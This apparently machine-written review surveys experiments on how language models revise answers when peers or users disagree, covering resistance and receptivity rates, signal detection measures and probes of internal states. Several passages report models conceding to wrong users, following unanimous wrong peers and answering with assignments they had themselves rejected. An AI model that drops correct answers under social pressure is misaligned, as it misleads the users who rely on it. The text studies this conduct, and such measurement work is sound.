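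Suppose pens come in packs of three, a pack costs $2, and the question is how much 12 pens cost. The right answer is $8.

| | Valid argument | Invalid argument |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Twelve pens are four packs. Four packs at $2 each cost $8. | A pack costs $2. Twelve pens are more than one pack, so they cost $8. |
| Wrong answer | Twelve pens are six packs. Six packs at $2 each cost $12. | A pack costs $2. Twelve pens are more than one pack, so they cost $12. |

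The two arguments in each column have almost the same wording, so style can't explain a difference between them. With harder questions, an experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Ask the receiver each question many times without peers, and record how often it gives each answer. Its starting answer should be one it actually gave, and the choice of questions shouldn't depend on how it reacted to peers.
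2. Select questions it gets wrong. For each, choose the right option and another wrong option that the receiver finds about equally plausible. A peer arguing for either one then disagrees with the same starting answer. A separate set of questions that the receiver gets right is needed to measure harmful revision.
3. Write a valid and an invalid argument for each of the two options, matching length, tone and number of steps. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes logical quality, which depends on whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient, from rhetorical quality, which includes clarity and emotional appeal. Only the logic should vary. The arguments should also match in whether they attack the receiver's answer, because *Arguments that Alter Minds* found that rationales against an answer had more effect than rationales for it.
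4. Have someone other than the writer check every argument, recording separately whether its premises are true and whether its conclusion follows. A proof checker can do this for formal mathematics.
5. Include a bare answer, a re-ask with no peer, and an argument taken from another question, edited only to name the option being tested. The borrowed argument has the form and length of real reasoning but is irrelevant.
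6. Measure the change in the probability of the peer's answer as well as flips.

A language model alone is a weak choice for the check in step 4. *ArgBench* (2026) reports that models asked to rate arguments tend to choose the middle of the scale, perhaps because it seems safe. Two checkers are better than one. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 both confirmed that all 40 of the paper's sound arguments were sound. But models can share blind spots, so human experts should check at least a sample.

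Like the unrelated reasoning in Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates, the borrowed argument controls for the effect of extra text. Extra text can have a large effect even when no peer is involved. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), adding an irrelevant passage to questions from a graduate economics exam reduced models' accuracy from 62% to 49%.

Counting flips can also miss a receiver's response to bad reasoning. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) varied the rationale in a message across five conditions, including a faithful rationale, a corrupted one and none. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the final answer stayed the same across all five conditions in 91% of examples, but the judgment of whether the answer was supported stayed the same in only 50%.

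#### Reading the results

Suppose the peer's message raises the probability of its answer by these amounts:

| | Valid argument | Invalid argument |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 40 points | 25 points |
| Wrong answer | 20 points | 5 points |

Validity adds 15 points in each row, and correctness adds 20 points in each column. The receiver evidently responds to the logic, but it also detects right answers in some other way, such as by using knowledge it didn't use the first time. A researcher who compared only valid arguments for right answers with invalid arguments for wrong ones would find a 35-point difference and could wrongly attribute all of it to argument quality.

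If all four arguments have the same effect as the bare answer, that suggests the receiver is ignoring the reasons. If the borrowed argument works as well as the relevant ones, that suggests the receiver is responding to the form or length of the text. A receiver that checks premises should resist the valid argument for the wrong answer when the false premise is easy to detect, as in the example of the six packs of pens, but may accept it when it doesn't know whether the premise is true.

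### Why a persuasive wrong argument can move a careful receiver

Accepting a wrong argument doesn't prove that a receiver was careless. Suppose it accepts 95% of sound arguments and only 20% of flawed ones. It is then 4.75 times as likely to accept the peer's argument if the peer's answer is right as if it is wrong. Even if the receiver ignores the peer's stance and is initially 70% sure of A and 30% sure of B, accepting an argument for B should raise its confidence in B to 67%. The receiver will sometimes switch to a wrong answer, but on average it gains from listening.

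Wrong arguments are hardest to catch when they are mostly right. One of Hao and colleagues' examples is about the standard GARCH model, which describes how the volatility of financial returns changes over time. The argument combines a true claim, that GARCH captures the tendency of volatile periods to cluster together, with a false one, that it also captures leverage effects, in which losses raise volatility more than gains do. A receiver that can check only the first claim will find no errors.

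Reasoning before answering helps only to a degree. When Zhao and colleagues turned on the receiver's reasoning mode, it adopted wrong answers about 10 percentage points less often in debates where persuaders shared their own reasoning. But a receiver can't catch an error by reasoning longer if it lacks the knowledge to recognize it.

The value of an argument also depends on how the peer came to write it. If a peer with a wrong answer can write ten independent flawed arguments and send the most convincing, there is an 89% chance that at least one would pass the receiver's check. A peer with the right answer could almost always find one that passes too, so a passing argument is only about 1.1 times as probable if the answer is right as if it is wrong. It should raise the probability of B from 30% to only 32%.

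Experiments with persuasive wrong arguments resemble this second case, because the writer sets out to make a wrong answer look right. The receiver usually isn't told this and may sensibly assume that the peer is explaining how it reached its answer. To test whether the receiver can distinguish the two cases, an experimenter could show it the same argument twice, once described as a peer's honest reasoning and once as the best case a model could make for an assigned answer. If the receiver believes the descriptions but changes its belief by the same amount both times, it isn't accounting for how the argument was selected.

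## Experiments with both right and wrong peers

Most of the messages in those experiments argued for wrong answers, and a receiver can get a perfect score on such a test by never changing its answers. Two rates are enough to distinguish a receiver that revises selectively from one that rarely revises. *Resistance* is the share of initially correct answers that a receiver keeps when peers give a wrong one. *Receptivity* is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects when peers give the right one. A receiver that ignores every message has 100% resistance and 0% receptivity.

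Suppose two receivers each start at 70% accuracy and hear from a peer that is right 75% of the time, whether or not the receiver is right. The first never changes an answer, so it stays at 70%. The second has 80% resistance and 70% receptivity, and keeps its answer when the peer agrees. Its accuracy rises to 82%, yet it would rank below the first in a test with only wrong peers.

### Is it easier to mislead a model than to correct it?

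In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Jiaming Qu, Lucheng Fu and Yibo Hu tested both directions with four open-weight models and 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, then saw one-line opinions from six named, scripted peers and answered again, with its first answer still in the conversation. The peers came in three versions:

- all six chose the right answer;
- all six chose the same wrong option, drawn at random; or
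- three chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong option.

The harmful revision rate rose from 15.6% with the mixed group to 62.9% with six wrong peers, while the beneficial revision rate rose from 32.7% with the mixed group to 51.5% with six right peers. Qu, Fu and Hu conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. The results vary more across individual models.

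| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful revision, mixed peers | 4.1% | 51.7% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Harmful revision, all peers wrong | 95.5% | 61.3% | 18.4% | 79.6% |
| Beneficial revision, mixed peers | 55.6% | 24.4% | 3.2% | 44.0% |
| Beneficial revision, all peers right | 98.2% | 39.9% | 5.0% | 59.0% |

The mixed group gives the right answer three votes and any wrong option at most one, so it isn't a neutral baseline. Switching to six wrong peers adds at least five votes for a wrong option, while switching to six right peers adds only three for the right answer. Qwen's beneficial rate started at 55.6% and rose by 42.6 points out of a possible 44.4. Mistral's beneficial rate rose by more than its harmful rate. The overall gap between harmful and beneficial revision is 11 points when the two unanimous groups are compared directly, but the gap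 between the two increases over the mixed group is 28 points.

The two rates also come from different questions, and the ones a model first got wrong are probably harder. Qu, Fu and Hu point out that this may limit how much right peers can help, especially since the peers gave no reasons. Lower confidence in wrong answers could have the opposite effect.

Another result avoids this problem by looking only at questions the models first got wrong. The models switched to the right answer 52.7% of the time when all peers agreed on it, and to a wrong answer 56.8% of the time when all peers agreed on that. The second figure would be higher if it excluded cases where the peers gave the receiver's own answer, since the receiver then had nothing to switch to. On the same questions, the models followed wrong peers at least as often as right ones, but the asymmetry is much smaller than in the headline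 figures.

The same study tested giving peers titles such as "team leader". As the number of peers with titles rose from one to five, models switched to those peers' answer about 30 percentage points more often when it was right and 28 points more often when it was wrong. But the peers without titles always gave the opposing answer, so the vote for the titled peers' answer also went from 1–5 to 5–1. The extra votes could explain the whole increase. When one peer in the mixed group received a title and the votes stayed the same, models switched to a wrong answer only 5 points more often and to a right answer about 2 points less often.

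### A comparison at equal peer support

Hao and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry when they showed peers' stances to the GPT-4o agents that had kept their answer on reflection.

Agents started out wrong in 1,811 cases. No peer was correct in 891 of these (49.2%), and a majority of peers was correct in only 205 (11.3%). Initially wrong agents adopted a right answer in 19% of the 1,811 cases, about the same as the 20% rate at which initially correct agents adopted a wrong one. In the 920 cases with at least one correct peer, initially wrong agents adopted a right answer 38% of the time.

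Initially correct agents also usually had more peers who agreed with them, which made them less likely to switch. Hao and colleagues therefore calculated the rates of beneficial and harmful adoption at each level of peer support, then averaged each rate across levels using the same weights. After this adjustment, beneficial adoption exceeded harmful adoption by 8.75 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 4.3 to 13.4. The difference was similar when agents also saw their peers' reasoning.

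| Peers who shared the receiver's first answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful adoption | 68.4% | 41.6% | 22.4% | 6.3% |
| Beneficial adoption, with at least one correct peer | 60.1% | 47.9% | 34.0% | 18.9% |

When three peers shared an agent's first answer, the agent was three times as likely to follow the remaining peer when that peer was right as when it was wrong. This suggests that agents have some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, although agents with the same peer support may not be equally confident.

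A follow-up used scripted peers to test how correct answers from peers affected GPT-4o's accuracy on 250 questions it had first got wrong. When none of the four peers was correct, accuracy was 5.6%. It rose to 14.0% when the lone dissenter gave the right answer instead of a wrong one, while the other three still agreed on a wrong answer. Accuracy was 61.2% with two correct peers, enough to break the wrong majority, and 89.2% with three.

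### How the two asymmetries can both occur

The studies put their receivers under different kinds of pressure. In Hao and colleagues' debates, the peers were real agents, and the receiver often had some support among them. The cases where it had none are the closest to facing six unanimous opponents, and in those the rate of harmful adoption (68.4%) was higher than the rate of beneficial adoption (60.1%). That group had only 98 harmful-side cases, so the difference could be due to chance, but it shows how one model might produce opposite asymmetries with different peers.

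Their baselines also treat unstable answers differently. Hao and colleagues excluded answers that changed on reflection, whereas Qu, Fu and Hu had no such control. In one condition of Qu, Fu and Hu's study, all six peers said only that they were unsure, and Mistral and Llama still changed about 44% of their answers. As in the earlier base-rate example, random changes make right answers wrong more often than they correct wrong ones. Qu, Fu and Hu also count a change from right to any wrong answer as harmful, while Hao and colleagues count only changes to an answer that a peer gave.

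Finally, GPT-4o may be better at recognizing a right answer than the models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The evidence that beneficial adoptions outnumber harmful ones in other models is weak. On MMLU-Pro, Hao and colleagues recorded 40 beneficial and 39 harmful adoptions for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 39 and 37 for Qwen3-Plus. Together, the two studies don't support a general rule that models are easier to mislead than to correct, or the reverse.

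### Resistance and receptivity in 23 models

Hussain and Nielbo measured both rates in their 23 models, which have 14 to 70 billion parameters. They used MMLU, the GPQA science questions, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without answer options. Average resistance was 74.9% on MMLU, 41.1% on GPQA and 17.8% on SimpleQA. Average receptivity, in the same order, was 59.6%, 70.0% and 94.3%.

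This is roughly what we should expect from receivers that use peers as evidence. On average, the models knew fewer of the answers to GPQA and SimpleQA, so they had less reason to keep their own. Hussain and Nielbo also estimate that lucky guesses made up about 12% of correct answers on MMLU and as many as 57% on GPQA. Giving up a lucky guess lowers a receiver's resistance score, even though the receiver had no good reason to defend that answer.

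They also varied the number of wrong peers and what those peers wrote. The table shows how often receivers gave up a right answer for the peers' wrong one, which the researchers call conformity.

| Wrong peers' message | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, bare answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three peers, with a fourth giving the right answer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four peers, bare answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
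| Four peers, each "absolutely certain" | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four peers, with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

On every dataset, peers that claimed to be certain were less persuasive to at least 21 of the 23 models. Peers that gave a reason were slightly more persuasive on average, but this held for only 12 to 16 models. The reason was a generic statement that the answer fit the standard interpretation, so this tests the effect of empty justification rather than argument.

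Hussain and Nielbo suggest that models treat a peer's certainty as a reason for distrust, but they tested these variations only with wrong peers. If receivers also discount right peers that claim to be certain, then such claims make receivers harder to persuade but no better at judging which peers to follow.

#### One trade-off for five methods

The researchers then tested five methods of reducing conformity that still required the model to answer immediately. Four added an instruction, such as telling the model to rely on its own expertise or to reconsider the question on its merits. The fifth, called Devil's Advocate, made one peer give a different wrong answer. No method significantly raised resistance without significantly lowering receptivity.

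On MMLU, the instruction to reconsider raised resistance by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. To improve both rates, the researchers wrote another instruction that told the model to change its answer only if it could identify a specific reason. This instruction raised resistance by 4.9 points but lowered receptivity by 10.7.

On each dataset, average resistance fell roughly linearly as average receptivity rose across the five methods and the original prompt. A straight line accounted for 80% to 90% of the variation in resistance. Six averaged points are weak evidence for a general law, but the slope was also negative within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and within all 23 on the other two datasets.

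Hao and colleagues found a similar effect when they told GPT-4o to think independently in the 20% of cases where it seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Harmful adoption in these cases fell by 1.4 points and beneficial adoption by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy.

#### When reasoning improved both rates

Unlike the other methods, step-by-step reasoning sometimes raised both resistance and receptivity. Hussain and Nielbo divided MMLU into 20 subjects whose answers a model can usually work out, such as mathematics and physics, and 37 that depend more on recall. In the first group, asking the model to reason before its second answer raised resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. It made little difference in the second group. On GPQA and SimpleQA, reasoning raised resistance but lowered receptivity, as the other methods did.

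The researchers chose this division after seeing the pattern across datasets. A rater who knew only the written rule classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way, so the division was at least consistent.

It is less clear that reasoning made the models better at using their peers. Nearly all of them had to give their first answer immediately and could reason only when asked again. A model that ignored its peers and solved the problem itself would correct some wrong answers, and the experiment would count these corrections as receptivity. A control that asked the models again, with reasoning but no peers, would show how many corrections came from the models' own work.

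When Qu, Fu and Hu allowed reasoning before both answers, harmful revision under unanimous wrong peers fell from 63.9% to 36.5%, but beneficial revision under unanimous right peers also fell, from 52.7% to 32.5%. The two studies used different models and questions, and questions that a model still gets wrong after reasoning may be especially hard. Even so, this result is consistent with the idea that the gain in receptivity in the other study came partly from solving the problem for the first time.

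### Separating discrimination from readiness to switch

Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, combines both rates. It assumes that a receiver has some degree of conviction that its peers are right and switches when that conviction passes a threshold. A receiver can have fewer harmful revisions because it distinguishes right peers from wrong ones or because its threshold is high.

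Let *H* be the share of right peer answers that the receiver accepts and *F* the share of wrong ones. The function *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so *z*(50%) = 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. *Sensitivity* and *bias* are then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2.

A higher *d*′ means better discrimination. A negative *c* means that the receiver switches readily, and a positive *c* means that it is reluctant to switch. For example, a receiver that accepts 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones has a *d*′ of about 1 and a *c* of about −0.5. A receiver that accepts 50% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones has the same *d*′ but a *c* of about +0.5. The second makes less than a third as many harmful revisions, though it is no better at telling right peers from wrong ones.

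Applied to the unanimous groups in Qu, Fu and Hu's study, with the beneficial rate as *H* and the harmful rate as *F*, the formulas give:

| | *H* | *F* | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.2% | 95.5% | 0.40 | −1.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.9% | 61.3% | −0.54 | −0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.0% | 18.4% | −0.74 | 1.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0% | 79.6% | −0.60 | −0.53 |

A test with only wrong peers would make Gemma look by far the best, since it abandoned 18.4% of its right answers while Qwen abandoned 95.5%. But Gemma also rejected nearly every correction, and it has the lowest *d*′ of the four. Qwen has the highest, although it followed almost any unanimous group.

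A model can have a negative *d*′ without preferring wrong peers, because the two rates come from different questions and *F* here includes changes to any wrong answer, not only the peers'. A receiver that ignored its peers and changed 10% of its answers at random, as in the earlier four-option example, would have a *d*′ of −0.55. Random changes could therefore account for much of Gemma's score.

Qwen's score has a different weakness. Near 100%, a small difference between the rates has a large effect on *d*′. The same 2.7-point gap, if centered on 50%, would give a *d*′ of only 0.07.

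The formulas also assume that conviction varies equally when peers are right and when they are wrong. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the theory that allows unequal variation. If Qwen's conviction varied 25% more when its peers were right, its corrected sensitivity would be about 0.8 instead of 0.4. If the conviction varied 20% less, the corrected sensitivity would be about zero. Estimating the difference in variation requires pairs of *H* and *F* at several thresholds, which graded confidence ratings could provide.

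For Hussain and Nielbo's models, the average MMLU rates give a *d*′ of 0.91 and a *c* of 0.21 with the original prompt. The instruction to reconsider lowered *d*′ slightly, to 0.80, and raised *c* to 0.54, so it mainly made the models more reluctant to switch. On subjects where a model can work out the answer, reasoning raised *d*′ from 0.87 to 1.37 and hardly changed *c*. The 1.37 includes any problems the models solved without their peers' help.

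When a peer sends only its answer, discrimination depends largely on how well signals such as confidence separate the receiver's own right answers from its wrong ones. *One Axis, No Brake* measured this separation in six model families, where the signals ranked a right answer above a wrong one 64% to 89% of the time. Under the equal-variation assumption, this corresponds to a *d*′ of about 0.5 to 1.7. Seeing the peer's answer could improve discrimination if the receiver recognizes an option it had overlooked.

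#### The same measures under pressure from users

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) applied signal detection theory to seven models' responses to a user who disagreed with them. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way four times. The user then pushed for a wrong answer if the model was right and for the right answer if it was wrong, using the same kinds of pressure in both cases. They counted a concession only when the model adopted the user's answer, not when it switched to a third answer.

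GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro discriminated best between right and wrong users, with *d*′ between 1.5 and 1.8. They gave in to a wrong user in at most 25% of conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models had a *d*′ below 0.9 and switched readily whether the user was right or wrong. Llama 3.3 70B conceded in 96% to 100% of conversations in both cases, which is too close to 100% for a useful estimate of *d*′.

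All the models except the GPT-6 pair accepted at least 79% of valid corrections. A test in which users were always right would therefore have favored the models that were worst at telling valid corrections from invalid ones.

Compared with plain disagreement, citing a textbook lowered the threshold for switching in five models and lowered *d*′ in four. The models couldn't consult the books. The books were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognized real titles had an extra clue. On average, though, the citations didn't reliably improve any model's discrimination.

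Basta and colleagues also told three models to change an answer only if a fresh check or verifiable evidence supported the change. When the user claimed authority, Llama's concessions to wrong users fell from 97% to 11%, but its acceptance of valid corrections also fell, from 99% to 38%. Its measured *d*′ improved under some kinds of pressure, partly because its rates were no longer close to 100%. GPT-6 Luna became more reluctant to switch but no better at telling valid corrections from wrong ones, and Ministral 3B's concession rate barely changed.

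The two rates again come from different questions. A model's response to users can also be a poor predictor of its response to peers.

### When following wrong peers is reasonable

A rational receiver may follow wrong peers if it has reason to think they are usually right, as in the earlier Bayesian example. This is a problem for experiments with scripted peers, and no formula for combining the two rates can fix it.

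Suppose four peers each answer correctly 60% of the time, independently of one another, and their errors are spread evenly over three wrong options. When all four agree, they will be right more than 99% of the time. A receiver that is 95% sure of answer A, and considers the other options equally likely, should become 87% sure of B if all four peers choose B. If an experimenter shows the receiver such unanimous groups only when A is right, the experimenter will record every switch to B as harmful.

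The same receiver would also accept every unanimous correction, so its *d*′ would be zero even though it correctly judged that four independent peers are stronger evidence than its own opinion. If all four were copies of a single source, the receiver should keep A. Most scripted prompts don't tell the receiver whether the peers are independent.

One remedy is to take the two rates from the experiment and apply them to a realistic mix of right and wrong peers. Consider only disagreements in which either the receiver or its peers are right. If the peers are right in a share *q* of these, following them improves accuracy on average when

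*q* > *F* / (*H* + *F*).

The threshold is 49% for Qwen2.5-7B and 79% for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma's threshold is high despite its low harmful revision rate because it accepts so few corrections. Both thresholds are based on the assumptions that the receiver would behave the same way with real peers and that real disagreements resemble those in the experiment.

#### Wrong messages from real models

Another remedy is to use messages that models actually produced. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a common arrangement in which one model drafts an answer and another, the receiver, reviews it. They tested five receivers on five question sets, with and without the draft. The receivers also had their own evidence, such as text passages or a database's structure.

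Drafts tended to help receivers when they were right and harm them when they were wrong. With a draft, receivers answered incorrectly in 297 of the 2,667 cases (11.1%) that they could get right on their own. The highest rate for any combination of receiver and question set was 32%. In 77 of the 82 harmful cases that the researchers checked, the receiver gave the same wrong answer as the draft.

To test whether the conclusion itself mattered, Gong and colleagues reversed it while keeping the message's evidence citations and format. In all 11 combinations they tested, accuracy fell when a right conclusion was changed to a wrong one and rose when a wrong one was changed to a right one. Labeling the message as unverified tool output, or giving no source, did not detectably change how often right answers became wrong.

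The original drafts came from a working model, so the receiver had some reason to trust them. This makes the losses more realistic than those caused by a script in which all peers agree, but not necessarily irrational. The receivers also had evidence, often enough to answer correctly, which gave them a stronger reason to resist than a first opinion alone would have.

Because right drafts improve accuracy, they also limit how much a filter can help. On database questions, removing a wrong draft raised accuracy by 10.9 points, while removing a right one lowered it by about twice as much. To break even, about 66% of the drafts a filter removes would have to be wrong. On one set of questions requiring several facts, 94% would have to be wrong.

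### Answers that are nearly right

All these measures treat an answer as either right or wrong, which can hide changes in its quality. *Beyond Correctness*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, instead uses ConceptARC, a set of puzzles whose answers are grids, so an experimenter can measure how far a proposed grid is from the correct one. A receiver that goes from ten wrong squares to two has improved, even though its answer is still incorrect.

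In this study, models were more likely to revise grids that were further from the solution. Their revisions of wrong grids tended to move toward the right answer, even when they didn't reach it. Models that started with the right grid were especially likely to abandon it when their wrong peers' grids were nearly correct.

These results show that a group can improve a poor answer without solving the puzzle, but that a peer's small mistake may be harder to resist than a large one. A count of right and wrong answers would miss both effects. Following a nearly correct peer also lowers a graded score less than an all-or-nothing one, because most of the grid remains right.

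Models could move somewhat toward the solution without peers, since a second attempt will often be better than an unusually bad first one. A re-ask control starting from the same wrong grid would measure that improvement.

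## Measurements inside the receiving model

A receiver's answers show that it changed its position, but not when it did so or which part of the prompt caused the change. Its written reasons are not a reliable source for these details, because a model generates them like any other text, and earlier work cited by Batra and colleagues found that they can misrepresent how it reached its answer. A receiver could settle on its peers' answer immediately after reading it, then write a page of analysis that has no effect on its own answer.

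An experimenter can examine the computation inside an open-weight model. The model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called its *internal state*, and a mechanism called *attention* carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The experimenter can stop the model before its last layer and read its next-token probabilities, block attention to part of the prompt, or overwrite some of the numbers and see whether the answer changes.

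### Stopping the receiver before it writes

Batra and colleagues examined responses where an agent had changed its answer during a debate. They cut the agent's written reasoning short, added the words that introduce a final answer, and checked which option was most probable. The earliest cut came after the agent had read its peers' messages but before it had written anything. If the most probable option already matched the agent's eventual choice, they counted the change as already fixed. They ran the same test on agents that had changed their answer while reflecting alone.

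| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answers already fixed, debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| Changed answers already fixed, reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |
| Average gap on questions with changes in both conditions | 40.9 points | 15.6 points | 35.9 points |

In debate, about half to two thirds of the changes didn't depend on anything the receiver wrote afterward. The effect is clearly weaker in Llama.

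The receiver's own reasoning also seems to have reversed few switches. Agents that kept their answer already favored it before writing 97% to 99% of the time. If a Qwen agent changed 100 answers and kept 900, a 1% mismatch among the kept answers would mean about nine possible reversals, compared with 65 switches already settled on reading.

Two controls on Qwen replaced the agent's reasoning with other text before forcing an answer. Neutral filler of the same length preserved the gap between debate and reflection (62.9% versus 15.6%), so the number of tokens doesn't explain it. Reasoning the model had written about a different question reduced the gap from 43 points to 4.6. Batra and colleagues take this to mean that merely resembling reasoning isn't enough for text to preserve the effect.

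However, the gap between the two rates closed mainly because the reflection rate rose from 22.3% to 48.0%. The debate rate fell only from 65.4% to 52.6%, so about half of the changes made in debate still appeared fixed. Perhaps the unrelated reasoning made the agent less likely to repeat its previous answer. Many questions have only two options, so on those any move away from the old answer counts as a match with the new one. The control therefore shows that unrelated text can easily change the forced answer, but it doesn't show that the peers' influence disappeared.

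### A rational receiver would also commit early

Batra and colleagues conclude that in many debate turns, the receiver's written reasoning elaborates a decision it has already made. That decision may still be warranted. In the earlier four-option example, a receiver gave A a probability of 70% and B 15%, then read answer B from a peer with 80% reliability and evenly spread errors. Its probability for B should rise to 68% as soon as it has read the message, without further reasoning. In reflection, no message arrives, so an ideal receiver would change its answer only after its own reasoning turned up something new. An ideal receiver would therefore also show a large gap between debate and reflection.

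An answer fixed before the receiver starts writing can also reflect the peers' arguments, because the receiver has already read them. In these models, a peer's reasoning generally influenced the receiver more than the peer's answer alone did.

Some evidence suggests that receivers weigh a message while reading it. In the track-record test described earlier, Batra and colleagues measured the receiver's log-odds right after the peer's message, before the receiver could write anything. All three models had already given more weight to a peer with a strong record than to one with a poor record. The same measurement could be taken after valid and invalid arguments. If the log-odds moved equally for both, and later reasoning didn't correct this, the receiver would have settled on an answer without using the quality of the argument.

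Early commitment is a more serious problem for anyone who judges a revision by reading the receiver's explanation. If the receiver fixed its answer before writing the explanation, the quality of the explanation doesn't show whether careful reasoning produced the change. This affects the model graders that rate sycophancy from debate transcripts.

### Whose text it is, and how it reaches the answer

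The relabeling test described earlier also measures the receiver before it writes. Labeling a text as the receiver's own at least doubled the odds of that text's answer in all three models. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt without changing its label altered the odds by at most about 3%.

This preference is hard to defend as a use of evidence. The peers were copies of the receiver, so the two responses were equally likely to be right on average. The prompt didn't include that fact, so the receiver might reasonably have given its own response more weight than a stranger's. But the receiver could read the full argument and check it, so the label added nothing.

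Batra and colleagues also traced how a peer's message reaches the answer. They blocked attention from all later tokens to disagreeing peers' messages, then compared the result with replacing those messages with filler. Blocking attention removed 132% of the peers' effect in Llama and 117% in Gemma. Figures above 100% mean that blocking had a larger effect than using filler, and the researchers interpreted them as "all of the effect".

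In Qwen, the block removed only 80% of the influence. Just eight of the model's 32 layers use ordinary attention, and the other 24 carry information forward in a running summary that the block doesn't affect. Studying attention alone would miss the remaining 20%.

Blocking attention to part of the receiver's own previous response instead increased the peers' influence, by 14% in Qwen and 20% in Gemma. This fits the relabeling result and the earlier finding that models tend to keep an answer when their context shows they gave it.

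Kawada and Kellis traced how a proposed number affected Llama-3.1-8B's answers to arithmetic problems. They copied internal states from a run with one proposed number into a run with another. In the early layers, the answer depended on the state at the proposed number's position. About 79% of the way through the network, the state at the answer's position became more important. In Qwen3-8B, this shift occurred at 81%.

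They also tested whether the model was merely copying a number from the prompt. Llama's acceptance of the number fell from 86% to 33% when the prompt attributed it, in the same place, to an unrelated problem. Most of the effect therefore depended on the number being proposed as an answer to the question Llama was given, though the remaining 33% acceptance suggests some copying.

These measurements don't show whether a revision was warranted, because even a perfect Bayesian would have to carry the peer's answer from the message to its reply.

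### Rejecting an answer and then using it

Kawada and Kellis make the strongest claim of unwarranted revision. They compared what models do with a proposed answer to what the models conclude when asked to check it. One family of tasks used logic puzzles with 8 to 14 true-or-false variables. Each puzzle lists clauses such as "x1 or x3 or not x6", and a solution must make every clause true. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses.

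Twelve open-weight models judged invalid puzzle assignments and, in separate queries, solved the same puzzles after a user or a tool had proposed those assignments. When they could write out their working, eleven models rejected 90% to 100% of the invalid assignments, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. But when solving the puzzles, the models answered with 93% to 100% of the assignments they had rejected. Qwen3-32B answered with every invalid assignment despite having rejected them all.

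If the receiver accepts an assignment after establishing that it breaks a clause, that could be much stronger evidence of excessive revision than a flip from right to wrong. A flip is an error only according to an answer key the receiver didn't have, and trust in a reliable peer may justify it. But an assignment that breaks a clause can't be a solution, however reliable its source, so accepting it contradicts the receiver's own finding.

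That argument requires the receiver to have the finding available when it answers, and these experiments don't establish that it did:

- **The checker could write out its working, but the solver couldn't.** The solving prompt demanded an immediate answer. When the models also had to check immediately, ten of the twelve did no better than chance at separating valid from invalid assignments. They may not have detected the error while solving, in which case trusting the source was reasonable.
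- **The checker with working saw only invalid assignments.** A model that called everything invalid would have scored 100%. In a separate test on individual clauses that corrected for this, eleven models scored 67% to 100%, where guessing would give 50%.
- **The models had to give some assignment.** Ministral-3B solved only 2.6% of the puzzles alone, so it usually had nothing better to offer and no way to say so.

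Results from physics and molecular biology partly answer the objection about working. In the 18 combinations of model and task where checking was informative, adoption of rejected answers ranged from 42% to 99% and exceeded 80% in 13 of them. Some of the solving prompts in these subjects allowed up to 4,096 tokens of working, but ten of the twelve models typically used 33 or fewer, so they mostly didn't use the room they had to check.

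Gemma-4-31B was the exception. On circuit and gene-finding problems, it adopted 45% of wrong answers in the third of cases where it wrote the least working and 21% in the third where it wrote the most. It adopted 93% of wrong answers when it had to answer immediately.

Kawada and Kellis also report that in 34 of 42 combinations, the adoption rates for rejected answers and for wrong answers overall differed by less than one percentage point. Part of this similarity is automatic, because the two groups are almost identical when a model rejects nearly every wrong answer.

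Arithmetic gives a fairer comparison because the models had to both check the proposed number and answer without writing out their working. For each one-unit rise in the log-odds of a "correct" verdict, the models moved 0.23 to 0.57 units further toward the proposed number when a user supplied it. When a tool supplied it, eight models moved 0.08 to 0.50 units further, and Llama-3.1-70B showed almost no additional movement. An ideal receiver would move one unit further if the verdict were well calibrated and based on new information.

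So these models gave their own checks some weight, but apparently too little. That conclusion depends on the verdicts being well calibrated. Kumaran and colleagues had to divide one model's scores by 3.3 to match its accuracy, and if these verdicts were equally overconfident, the right weight would be about 0.3.

A cleaner experiment would keep both steps in one conversation. The receiver would first check a peer's answer, showing its working. With its verdict still in the prompt, it would then answer the question, with the option of saying that it had found no solution. If it still gave an answer it had just shown to be impossible, it would be contradicting evidence in its own prompt.

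### Changing the internal state

Interventions on the internal state can avoid the timing problem because they test information present during the same run. Kawada and Kellis used the last-digit check from the earlier example, where the answer to 4 × 28 + 15 must end in 7. They looked for a pattern in the internal state that distinguished proposed numbers with the right last digit from those with the wrong one. On new problems, this pattern separated the two groups with a score of 0.84 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.75 in Gemma-4-E4B, compared with about 0.47 when the labels were scrambled.

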